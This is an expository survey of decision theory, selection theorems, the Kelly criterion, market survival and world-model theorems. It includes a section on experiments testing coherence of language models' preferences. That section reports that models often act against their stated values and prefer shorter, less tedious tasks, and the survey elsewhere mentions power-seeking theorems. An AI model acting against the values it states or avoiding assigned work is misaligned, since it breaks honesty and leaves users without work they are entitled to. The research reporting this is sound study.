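- causal expected utility of *A* = Σ P(if *A* were done, *S* would hold) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. Lewis preferred Σ P(*K*) × *u*(*A*, *K*), where each *K* is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts. She can't affect which of these hypotheses is true, so the formula uses the same probabilities for every act. The two causal formulas give the same results in ordinary cases.

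The evidential and causal formulas also give the same answer for the student, but they can give different answers for Nora. Suppose she tends to feel like driving on the same mornings as everyone else in town. She thinks a jam is 40% likely on days when she drives, 10% likely on days when she takes the train, and 20% likely overall. The evidential formula uses the 40% figure for driving, which makes driving worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she should take the train, which is worth 7. The causal formula uses the overall 20%, because her car doesn't cause the jam, which makes driving worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she should drive.

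The usual example is a lesion that causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, although smoking itself is harmless. Evidential theorists reply to such cases with the tickle defence. If Nora notices her urge to drive before she decides, she has already learned what she can about the traffic from the urge, and she learns nothing more from her decision. Both formulas then use the same probability of a jam.

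The axioms of rational preference don't settle whether causal or evidential decision theory is right. James Joyce proved a representation theorem in 1999 that yields either theory, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case of conflict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he foresaw that she would take only that box, and nothing if he foresaw that she would take both. The agent knows all this and cares only about money.

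| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%. The evidential expected utility of taking one box is then 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and that of taking both is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher evidential expected utility whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

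The causal calculation gives the opposite answer. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the agent's choice cannot change its contents. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000 × *p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000 × *p* + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 whatever *p* is.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports the causal answer with a story about a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, so it is odd to take only the opaque box.

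An evidential agent will even pay to avoid information. Suppose that, before she chooses, the predictor threatens to show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. If she looks inside, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. She therefore expects only $11,000 if she refuses to pay, but $890,000 if she pays and then takes only the opaque box.

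### Does it matter that one-boxers end up richer?

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so leave with more money, on average $990,000 against $11,000. Causal theorists accept these figures but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket makes nobody rich. On this view, one-boxers are rich because the predictor gave them a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, even though they took the smaller sum. Causal theorists can also grant that anyone who expects to meet the predictor should first become the kind of person who takes one box. They say that acquiring this disposition would be rational even though the act it leads to is not.

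Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that some problems reward bad rules. A predictor might pay a million dollars to anyone who decides by picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that would be no argument for choosing alphabetically. Newcomb's problem is different because its predictor pays people for what they will do, not how they decide, so anyone who predictably takes one box can collect, whatever their reason. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, and suggest that a good decision theory should do at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem.

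There is still no precise definition of a fair decision problem. It isn't enough that outcomes depend only on what the players do. Suppose someone punishes every player who acts as one particular agent would. The punishment depends only on the players' actions, yet that agent is punished whatever it does.

Appeals to success don't resolve Newcomb's problem, because both sides can make them. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, people who take both boxes leave with more than people who face the same contents and take one. But among all people who face the predictor, those who take one box leave with more. Who counts as successful therefore depends on whether we compare agents who face the same box contents or all agents who face the same predictor. The causal theorist has the better case if rationality means making the best of one's situation, and the one-boxer does if it means having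 the traits of agents who do well.

Evidential theory can't rely on the second standard in general. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an honest predictor who finds out whether an agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is clean and she will pay, or it is infested and she won't. The letter explains all this. An evidential agent who receives it pays, because paying proves that she has no termites. But paying has no effect on whether the house is infested. Agents who would refuse have termites just as often as agents who would pay, and they keep their $1,000. The tickle defence doesn't help, because however well she knows her own motives, paying would still be evidence that her house is clean.

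Causal theory has trouble with a case called Death in Damascus. Death, a perfect predictor, tells a woman he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he has already arranged to be in whichever city he predicted she would choose. If she expects to stay, fleeing looks better, and if she expects to flee, staying looks better. For $1, she can let a coin toss that Death cannot foresee choose her city, which would give her an even chance of surviving. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she calculates that going to the city less likely to contain him already gives her at least an even chance, and she declines to pay for the coin. Yet she also believes that without the coin she will certainly die. The rule is hard to defend because it makes her act on a chance of survival she doesn't think she has.

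In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Boris Kment holds that Newcomb cases support causal decision theory, while examples from Arif Ahmed support evidential decision theory. He concludes that a new account is needed to get all of them right. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when agents imagine acting differently, evidential agents keep too many of the correlations between their act and the world, and causal agents keep too few.

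### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Functional decision theory is close to updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai put forward in 2009. An updateless agent follows the policy, covering every possible observation, that would have looked best before she observed anything, rather than choosing the act that looks best given what she has seen. A functional agent treats her decision as the output of a procedure and chooses the output that would lead to the best results, taking into account everything else that depends on the same procedure. In Newcomb's problem, both agents take one box because the predictor's forecast depends on how they decide.

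Both also disagree with evidential and causal theory about a case due to Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if he believes that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival, and he can tell whether a promise to pay is sincere 99% of the time. Once she is in the city, an evidential agent has no reason to pay, since the ride is over and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. A causal agent has no reason to pay either. While still in the desert, each knows that she would not pay, so neither can sincerely promise to, and the driver usually leaves them there.

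An updateless agent compares the two policies. Suppose that dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. A policy of paying gives her a 99% chance of a ride that costs $1,000 and a 1% chance of death, an expected loss of $10,990. A policy of not paying gives her a 99% chance of death, an expected loss of $990,000. So she pays, even when she is already safe in the city.

Causal and evidential agents would bind themselves in advance to pay if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act as though one had, even without advance warning or a means of binding oneself.

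The same reasoning has less attractive results in other cases. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless she sends him $1,000. He starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. A functional agent refuses to pay, so she is seldom blackmailed. But if the blackmailer wrongly predicts that she will pay and starts the program, she still refuses, as long as such mistakes happen to fewer than one refuser in a thousand. She then loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because agents who refuse do better on average. A causal theorist will answer that this agent knows she is not in the average case.

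### What each rule has to know

An evidential agent needs only a probability distribution, but it has to cover her own acts. If she is certain that she will take $1 when she could take $100, she can't calculate the value of taking $100, because a probability conditional on an event with probability zero is undefined. Leaving a little doubt may not be enough. Suppose she takes the $1 except on the rare occasions when a cosmic ray disturbs her brain, and each disturbance leads to a $1,000 hospital check-up. Taking $100 is then evidence of a disturbance, so she takes $1, which maintains the correlation between taking $100 and being disturbed.

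A causal agent needs to know which things her acts affect. In the formalism of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, she represents this with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, she sets the variable for that act directly, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from her act to the opaque box, so its contents stay the same in her calculation.

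A functional agent sets a different variable, the output of her own decision procedure. Her graph must include everything that depends on that output, including the predictor's forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, each adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly showing a different answer while the other still shows 7,336. In the smoking case, the lesion that causes cancer isn't a prediction of the agent's decision, so the graph has no arrow from her decision procedure's output to the lesion, and a functional agent smokes.

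Pearl gave an account of how to discover causal dependencies from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for the non-causal dependencies that functional decision theory also uses, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An agent whose procedure in fact outputs "one box" has to consider what would follow if it output "both", which is like asking what would follow if a sum had a different answer. Until someone explains how to answer such questions, the theory gives definite advice only when the person describing the problem has already specified the dependencies.

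*Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes the difficulty to the agent being part of the world it reasons about, which may contain several things that closely resemble the agent. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments.

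### What a learner settles on

Some learning programs have no world model. In value-based reinforcement learning, a program tries acts, keeps an estimate of the reward that follows each one, and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), asked what such programs learn when rewards depend on their acts and also on their policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose those acts. In their example of a self-driving car, careful driving would look good if the car drove carefully on randomly chosen days, but once other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they may start cutting in front of it.

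In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the program's probabilities but not which act it will draw. Let *p* be the probability that the program takes only the opaque box. That box contains 10 with probability *p* and is otherwise empty, while the transparent box always contains 5. Taking one box earns 10*p* on average, and taking both earns 10*p* + 5. The policy's overall average is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when the program always takes one box. But a program that nearly always takes one box earns about 10 when it does so and about 15 when it occasionally takes both. These results shift it towards taking both, and its average income falls towards 5.

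Bell, Linsefors and their co-authors call a policy ratifiable if every act it might choose is a best act, given that the agent is following that policy. They prove that a program can settle only on a ratifiable policy when three conditions hold: it keeps exploring, its estimates become accurate, and it ends up choosing the acts it rates highest. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. If the program stops exploring, the theorem no longer rules out that it settles on taking only one box.

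The result depends on what the predictor can see. If she forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the program can't randomise in ways she can't foresee, the problem becomes an ordinary learning task in which the program can observe that one-boxing earns more. An earlier experiment by Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution that maximises expected utility.

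A program may also never converge on a policy. In the 2021 version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the program's probabilities but not which city it will pick. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with probability one half. A common type of learner, epsilon-greedy, almost always takes the act it rates highest and explores with a small probability that shrinks towards zero. It can't give the two cities equal probability, so it can't converge. Softmax learners can mix the two because they choose acts they rate higher more often, but not exclusively. In simulations of an asymmetric version of the problem, they reliably found the right mixture if they became more selective slowly enough.

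Even softmax learners can fail to converge. The 2021 paper constructs a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is an equal mixture, but a learner near that mixture tends to move away from it. It proves that, under a condition softmax learners can meet, the learner's policy almost surely never converges. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the same is true of a rock-paper-scissors game in which the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In simulations of this game, learners kept switching between moves.

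These failures come from attaching values to acts. Other researchers have studied learners that attach values directly to policies. These learners usually converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. In the 2021 Newcomb problem, such a learner would compare an income of 10 with an income of 5 and take one box.

The source of the reward also affects which decision theory describes an agent's behaviour. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer, who scores each act by its expected utility. Both need a decision theory, the overseer to calculate the scores and the agent to choose acts that will score well. Whose theory describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation, so an agent designed to use causal decision theory may still act as evidential decision theory recommends.

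## Selection theorems and what competition favours

Gustafsson counts cyclic preferences as irrational even in a person who never meets an exploiter, whereas selection theorems are about which agents last. Wentworth defined a selection theorem in 2021 as a result about which agent type signatures a process such as natural selection, machine training or economic competition will select for in some broad class of environments.

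In programming, a function's type signature is the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. "Add one" and "double" have the same signature, since each turns a number into a number. An agent's type signature covers its parts (such as goals and a world model), what passes between them, and how they correspond to the physical system that makes up the agent.

adamk (2022), in *Understanding Selection Theorems*, illustrates the idea with an engineer who is testing floor-cleaning robots. One robot prefers a polished floor until the floor is polished, and then prefers it bare, so it applies and removes polish for ever. It also treats whatever its camera shows as the room it is in, and a photograph of another room is enough to fool it. A second robot has a stable ranking of floors and remembers where it is. If the engineer keeps scrapping the worse design, the surviving robots will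 have consistent goals and a world model that is separate from the camera image, although the engineer never asked for either.

A selection theorem usually assumes some parts of the signature and derives others. The results below all come from Wentworth's *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021).

| Result | Assumed | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorems | The agent acts by taking bets on outcomes that the environment specifies | One utility function and one probability distribution |
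| Kelly criterion | The same, with repeated independent bets and stakes up to the agent's whole wealth | The utility is the logarithm of wealth |
| Subagents argument | The same as for coherence, but the agent has an internal state that nobody can bet on | Several utility functions |

Many selection theorems only describe the best strategy, or show that every other kind of strategy is dominated. They don't include a selection process, so the reader has to supply one that removes the other strategies.

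### The Kelly criterion

John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published his rule for sizing bets in 1956. Suppose a gambler can bet again and again at even money and wins 60% of the time. If she stakes a fraction *f* of her wealth, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over a long run she wins close to 60% of her bets, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per bet by about

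*g*(*f*) = 0.6 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. If she wants the fastest long-run growth, about 0.020 (2%) per bet, she should stake a fifth of her wealth each time. The table shows what happens to £100 over 100 bets. The "typical" column assumes exactly 60 wins.

| Stake | Growth per bet | Typical result | Average result |
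|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | £450 | £724 |
| 20% | 0.020 | £749 | £5,050 |
| 40% | −0.002 | £78 | £220,000 |
| 100% | ruin | £0 | £8.3 billion |

Staking everything gives the highest average because each bet multiplies expected wealth by 1.2. But the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten bets. If she survives, she has 1,024 times what she started with, and these rare cases account for the whole average.

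Under Kelly's assumptions, gamblers who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth achieve the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. Wentworth finds the result interesting because it predicts that the agents we find where those assumptions hold will maximise expected log wealth, but gives no philosophical reason why anyone should want to.

### Is it also advice?

SimonM (2021), in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, argued that the Kelly rule is useful because bets are repeated. Winnings compound, and a gambler who ignores this can lose money over time on bets that each look good on their own.

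Abram Demski (2021), in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, replied that repetition by itself doesn't change which stake is best. Suppose the gambler values every pound equally. Because the bets are independent, their expected multiples multiply, so two all-in bets give 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 and two Kelly bets give 1.04 × 1.04 ≈ 1.08. Going all in is therefore best for her however many bets she makes. Anyone who thinks it mad to go all in every time doesn't value every pound equally, and if the Kelly stakes look sensible to her, her utility must be roughly logarithmic in money.

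One could instead defend Kelly as the rule that does best in typical cases. Wentworth pointed out that maximising the median, the mode or any fixed percentile of wealth leads to the Kelly stakes. Demski thinks these are poor aims, since someone who maximises the median doesn't care how bad the worst 49% of results are. If Kelly were best at every percentile at once, everyone who prefers more money to less would have reason to follow it, but Demski explains in the comments on his post that Kelly achieves this only in the limit. After any finite number of bets, a gambler who stakes everything each time does better at the extreme percentile where she wins every bet.

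In the comments on SimonM's post, Wentworth answered that he and Demski were asking different questions. Demski was asking whether maximising expected utility leads to good performance. It doesn't always, because some utility functions lead almost surely to ruin. Wentworth was asking whether good performance implies maximising expected utility. In this case it does, because the best performers act like maximisers with logarithmic utility. Natural selection could therefore eliminate most possible expected utility maximisers and still produce only expected utility maximisers.

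Demski agreed that he had been mixing up the two questions, and that trading strategies that evolved under conditions like Kelly's would resemble Kelly's. He still found the account piecemeal, because it uses one layer of theory to establish that agents maximise some expected utility and a separate layer to establish which utility function they have. If realistic agents systematically avoid certain utility functions, the first layer alone is a poor description of them.

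This mostly settles the dispute. The Kelly rule describes who will be rich after many bets of this kind, and it is advice only for someone whose aims fit it. Those aims could include beating other people, since no other strategy has more than an even chance of finishing ahead of Kelly's. The description may also need qualifying. Demski looked briefly at work on a more literally evolutionary model, in which Kelly bettors appeared to do best only some of the time.

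### Do markets favour accurate beliefs?

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on what the other traders do. Suppose Ruth and Tom have £100 each and bet every day on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each bets all their wealth, splitting it between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. The bets form a common pool, which is paid out to the winning bets in proportion to their size. Ruth knows the true probabilities, so she puts £60 on heads and £40 on tails. Tom thinks the coin is fair and puts £50 on each. If it lands heads, Ruth gets £109 and Tom gets £91. If it lands tails, she gets £89 and he gets £111.

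Each head multiplies the ratio of Ruth's wealth to Tom's by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 a day. After 500 days with 300 heads, Ruth has over 20,000 times as much as Tom.

Ruth and Tom both follow Kelly's rule, given what they believe. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that a trader who doesn't follow it may lose out even with accurate beliefs. Suppose Ruth still knows the odds but likes risk, and puts 80% of her wealth on heads. The logarithm of the ratio of her wealth to Tom's now changes by an average of 0.6 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.085 a day. Tom ends up with nearly everything because his bets, though based on wrong beliefs, are closer than hers to the Kelly bets for the true odds.

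Blume and Easley's 1992 model fixed how much traders save. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni let them choose, and found that attitudes to risk no longer affected who survived. If traders are equally patient and can bet on or insure against every event, those who predict accurately survive and those who go on predicting badly lose their share of the wealth. In 2006 Blume and Easley extended this result, showing that survival in such complete markets depends only on beliefs and patience, provided that the economy's total resources stay within bounds. An error like Tom's puts him at a disadvantage of 0.020 a day, so he could still outlast Ruth if she discounted the future about 2% a day more heavily than he did. If some risks can't be traded, the result fails, and accurate traders can lose out to inaccurate ones. For example, an over-optimistic investor may survive because her optimism makes her save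 more.

This kind of selection also depends on who is competing. If nobody in the market knows the true odds, the least mistaken of several equally patient traders will take over, even if her beliefs are poor.

### Agents that behave like committees

Ruth and Tom's pool behaves like a single agent when both follow Kelly's rule. At first 55% of the money is on heads. After each toss, that share changes exactly as the probability of heads would for one person who began by thinking Ruth and Tom equally likely to be right about the coin. Wentworth notes that a market of Kelly bettors is in general equivalent to one maximiser of expected utility. Most markets are not equivalent to any single maximiser, which economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent. This is awkward for the coherence theorems, because a financial market is the standard example of a system that no other strategy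 dominates.

Wentworth attributes the problem to internal state. A market's response to an offer depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on past trades, and nobody can bet on that distribution. The usual theorems don't allow for this kind of state. Wentworth's subagents argument does, and he concludes from it that an undominated agent may act like a committee whose members have different utility functions. Its choices are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available alternative would be better for one member without being worse for another.

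Suppose a café has two owners, one who cares only about profit and one who cares only about free time. They change their plan only if neither objects. Their current plan scores 4 for profit and 2 for free time.

| | Profit | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| Present plan | 4 | 2 |
| Close on Mondays | 5 | 5 |
| Open late | 8 | 3 |

Suppose a business has two owners who each score the possible plans, and they accept a change only if it helps one of them and harms neither. If someone first suggests closing on Mondays, they agree, and then refuse to switch to opening late. If someone first suggests opening late, they agree, and then refuse to switch to closing on Mondays. No single ranking explains their behaviour, because the plan they end up with depends on the order of the offers. They aren't indifferent between the two plans either, since raising both owners' scores for opening late by 0.1 would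 not make them switch to it from closing on Mondays. But their rule ensures that no series of offers can lead them back to a plan they gave up.

Wentworth proved this only for choices without probabilities and conjectured the version with uncertainty. Under uncertainty, the café is also open to the objection he later made with David Lorell, that agents with gaps in their preferences forgo gains. Suppose the owners now close on Mondays and expect one offer, which is equally likely to be a plan scoring 8 and 3 or one scoring 3 and 8. If they decide when the offer comes, one of them will refuse it, and they stay at 5 and 5. If they bind themselves in advance to accept either plan, they average 5.5 each, and the café acts like one agent that gives profit and free time equal weight. How far competition favours committees over single maximisers therefore depends partly on whether the members can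 make binding agreements before they know who will gain.

### From dominated to eliminated

A proof that one strategy dominates another doesn't show that the dominated one will disappear. According to Wentworth, that further conclusion requires a rich enough set of strategies, a process that can find the better ones, and a real situation that fits the theorem's assumptions.

The trader with cyclic preferences loses money only if somebody offers her the right swaps in the right order. Where nobody deals in A, B and C, her preferences don't put her at a disadvantage. Competition also won't remove her if everyone else has the same preferences, because there is no better trader to take her place.

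Selection may not produce the best possible design. *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that selection favours "broad" optima, meaning designs that still work well after small changes. Natural selection can't reach even a very fit organism if every organism a few mutations away does badly, and the same is true of the small adjustments that train a neural network. Selection also works on a limited sample of situations, which favours designs that keep working when the environment shifts a little.

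The loss must also be large enough, and the competition long enough, for the difference to show. Ruth's advantage over Tom is small compared with the luck of the coin. After ten days, Tom is ahead in 37% of cases. After 100 days he is ahead in about 18%, and after 500 days in about 1%. If traders retire after a few months, many traders like Tom will still be ahead when they retire.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes the more basic objection that coherence arguments establish little without an extra assumption, such as that the agent wants some resource only as a means to other things. Without such an assumption, an observer can't tell whether an agent has wasted something or spent it on something it wanted. The cyclic trader who pays 3 to get back to where she started may enjoy swapping. But if she wants money only for what it buys, she has plainly wasted it.

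In a selection argument, the resource must also determine which agents survive. Money does this for traders, but other cases are less clear. adamk points out that reproductive fitness is a useful label for living things but not a physical quantity that an organism holds and spends, and that a better theorem would derive the resource instead of assuming it. Wentworth suggests a possible approach using Alexander Turner's theorems, according to which the best strategies for most goals involve similar "power-seeking" actions. Power might then serve as the common measure where there is no money. Even with a suitable resource, the agents that survive need not be those that maximise its expected amount, as the example of the all-in gambler shows.

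### Coherence in trained language models

Training is the selection process that matters most for AI systems, and unlike a market, it usually involves no rival traders and nobody offering money pumps. Edouard Harris, commenting on Wentworth's post, describes neural network training as selection without competition. One reviewer of Wentworth's programme doubts that "agent" is the right category for some powerful systems, such as language models that have learned only to predict text. We therefore need experiments to find out whether trained models have coherent preferences.

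Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put it to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. Then they fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome *x* a utility with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², so that

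P(the model prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) ),

where Φ turns a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. The better the fit, the more the answers look like those of an agent with one noisy utility function.

The fit improved with model size. Random answers would put a quarter of all triples of outcomes into a cycle, but the largest models did so with fewer than 1%. More capable models also gave lotteries values closer to the average utility of their prizes, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. In answer to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time.

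Some of this structure comes from the method itself. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't report that two outcomes were incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but they would need something like Thornley's small-bonus test to tell a preferential gap from indifference. Pooling answers across the two orders in which the options were presented also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent. The models were also only stating preferences, and nothing depended on their answers.

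*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the last problem by making 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. But some weaker models strongly tended to choose whichever option was in a particular position. Without the six most affected models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For tasks drawn from real occupations, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25 among 13 models, which could easily be due to chance.

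Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if the worry is that someone could exploit the models. But the filtered figures are a better test of whether more capable models have more orderly goals, because a model that picks by position is hardly responding to the tasks.

Other results are mixed. According to Wang and colleagues, Yamin and co-authors (2026) also compared models' revealed and stated preferences and found only moderate coherence. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried using models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. Huang and co-authors (2026) found that different models state nearly identical values but often act against them. We may therefore learn little about what drives a model's behaviour from its answers, even when they are consistent.

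Neither of the two main experiments shows that training removed incoherent preferences because they hurt performance. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities also become more alike as the models get larger, and suggest that overlapping training data causes this. If so, some of the coherence may come from the text the models learned from, without any penalty for incoherence.

Wang and colleagues offered models a shorter or a longer version of the same task. For the same length of output, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models, even though developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But in training, developers mostly set a task and reward the result, and seldom let a model choose between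 tasks. A preference for interesting work may therefore not reduce the model's reward, in which case selection would not remove it, just as cyclic preferences lose an agent no money if no dealer offers the trades that exploit them. Wang and colleagues could not check where the preference comes from, because they had no access to the models from before their training as assistants.

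## What successful agents must know about their environment

The selection theorems described so far mostly concern an agent's goals. Others are meant to prove that any agent that does well enough must have a world model. The oldest of these is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict. They proved that, under some strong assumptions, a regulator that minimizes entropy responds to each state of the system in one fixed way. They interpreted this fixed set of responses as a model of the system.

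The proof shows less than the title claims because, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the regulator's fixed response to each state could be the same in every state. Suppose Nora wants her arrival to vary as little as possible. If she always takes the train, she arrives on time but rushed whether the bridge is clear or jammed. She is then a perfect regulator, even if she doesn't know there is a bridge. She would also be a perfect regulator if she stayed in bed and missed every interview, because entropy does not measure whether an outcome is good.

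Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021. His regulator observes something about the system and must store whatever it will need before it learns which of many possible tasks it faces. Suppose the tasks are so varied that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states, given what the regulator observed, would change the best act in at least one of them. The regulator's memory must then preserve all of those probabilities. Always taking the train is no longer good enough if Nora may also have to advise a lorry driver or bet on the traffic. The later theorems use the same idea, that an agent needs a model because it doesn't know in advance what it will have to do.

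### New environments and new goals

The first step towards the recent results was *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), in which Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Nora could predict traffic jams by counting umbrellas in the street, but this would stop working if a shop gave away umbrellas on a dry day. To cope with that change and many others, she has to know that rain causes both the umbrellas and the jams.

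The 2025 paper keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. It addresses an old dispute in AI over whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal representation of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that it doesn't, and that the world is its own best model. Developers have since trained many capable systems without building in a world model. Richens and colleagues asked whether such a system could become good at a wide range of goals without learning one on its own.

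The environment has a finite number of states and acts. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. An act in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities to within limited error.

A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, and it may have a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

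The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to a certain depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time. Failure rate is therefore a kind of regret. The agent's preferences don't have to satisfy any axioms, and the theorem applies regardless of how its designers built or trained it.

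### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the left button and then have the door open *at most k* times in the next ten pushes, or press the right button and then have the door open *more than k* times. Its first act commits it to one of the two. It can always get back to the door, however long that takes, so its chance of success with either option depends only on the door.

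| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left when *k* reaches 7. Someone who has never seen the door can ask the robot the question for each value of *k*, watch only which button it presses, and conclude that the door opens on about seven pushes in ten.

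A robot with a failure rate of one half gives a less precise estimate. It may press the worse button whenever that button offers at least half the better one's chance of success. It can therefore press either button when *k* is 6 or 7, but must press the better one when *k* is 5 or 8. This means it can switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. More pushes make the estimate more precise, because the proportion of openings varies less over a long series.

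If *P* is the true probability, *P̂* the estimate and *n* the depth of the goals, Richens and his co-authors prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. The button adds one more, so a goal with fifty pushes has depth 101. If *P* is 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/100) ≈ 0.07 for an agent with a failure rate of zero and √(0.5/50) = 0.10 for one with a failure rate of one half. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a hundredth as often as an optimal agent must still contain a model accurate to within 0.07 if it does so on goals of depth 10,001.

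The bound is less informative about rare events. If the door opens on one push in a hundred, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.014, which is more than the probability itself. A perfect robot would bet on no openings in fifty pushes whether the door opens that rarely or never opens at all.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The proof gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and a second theorem explains why. If we only ask the robot to achieve things with its next action, it can do this perfectly by knowing only which action is most likely to work. We may be able to infer from its choices that pushing the door is at least as likely to open it as kicking it, but not whether pushing works nine times in ten or once in a hundred.

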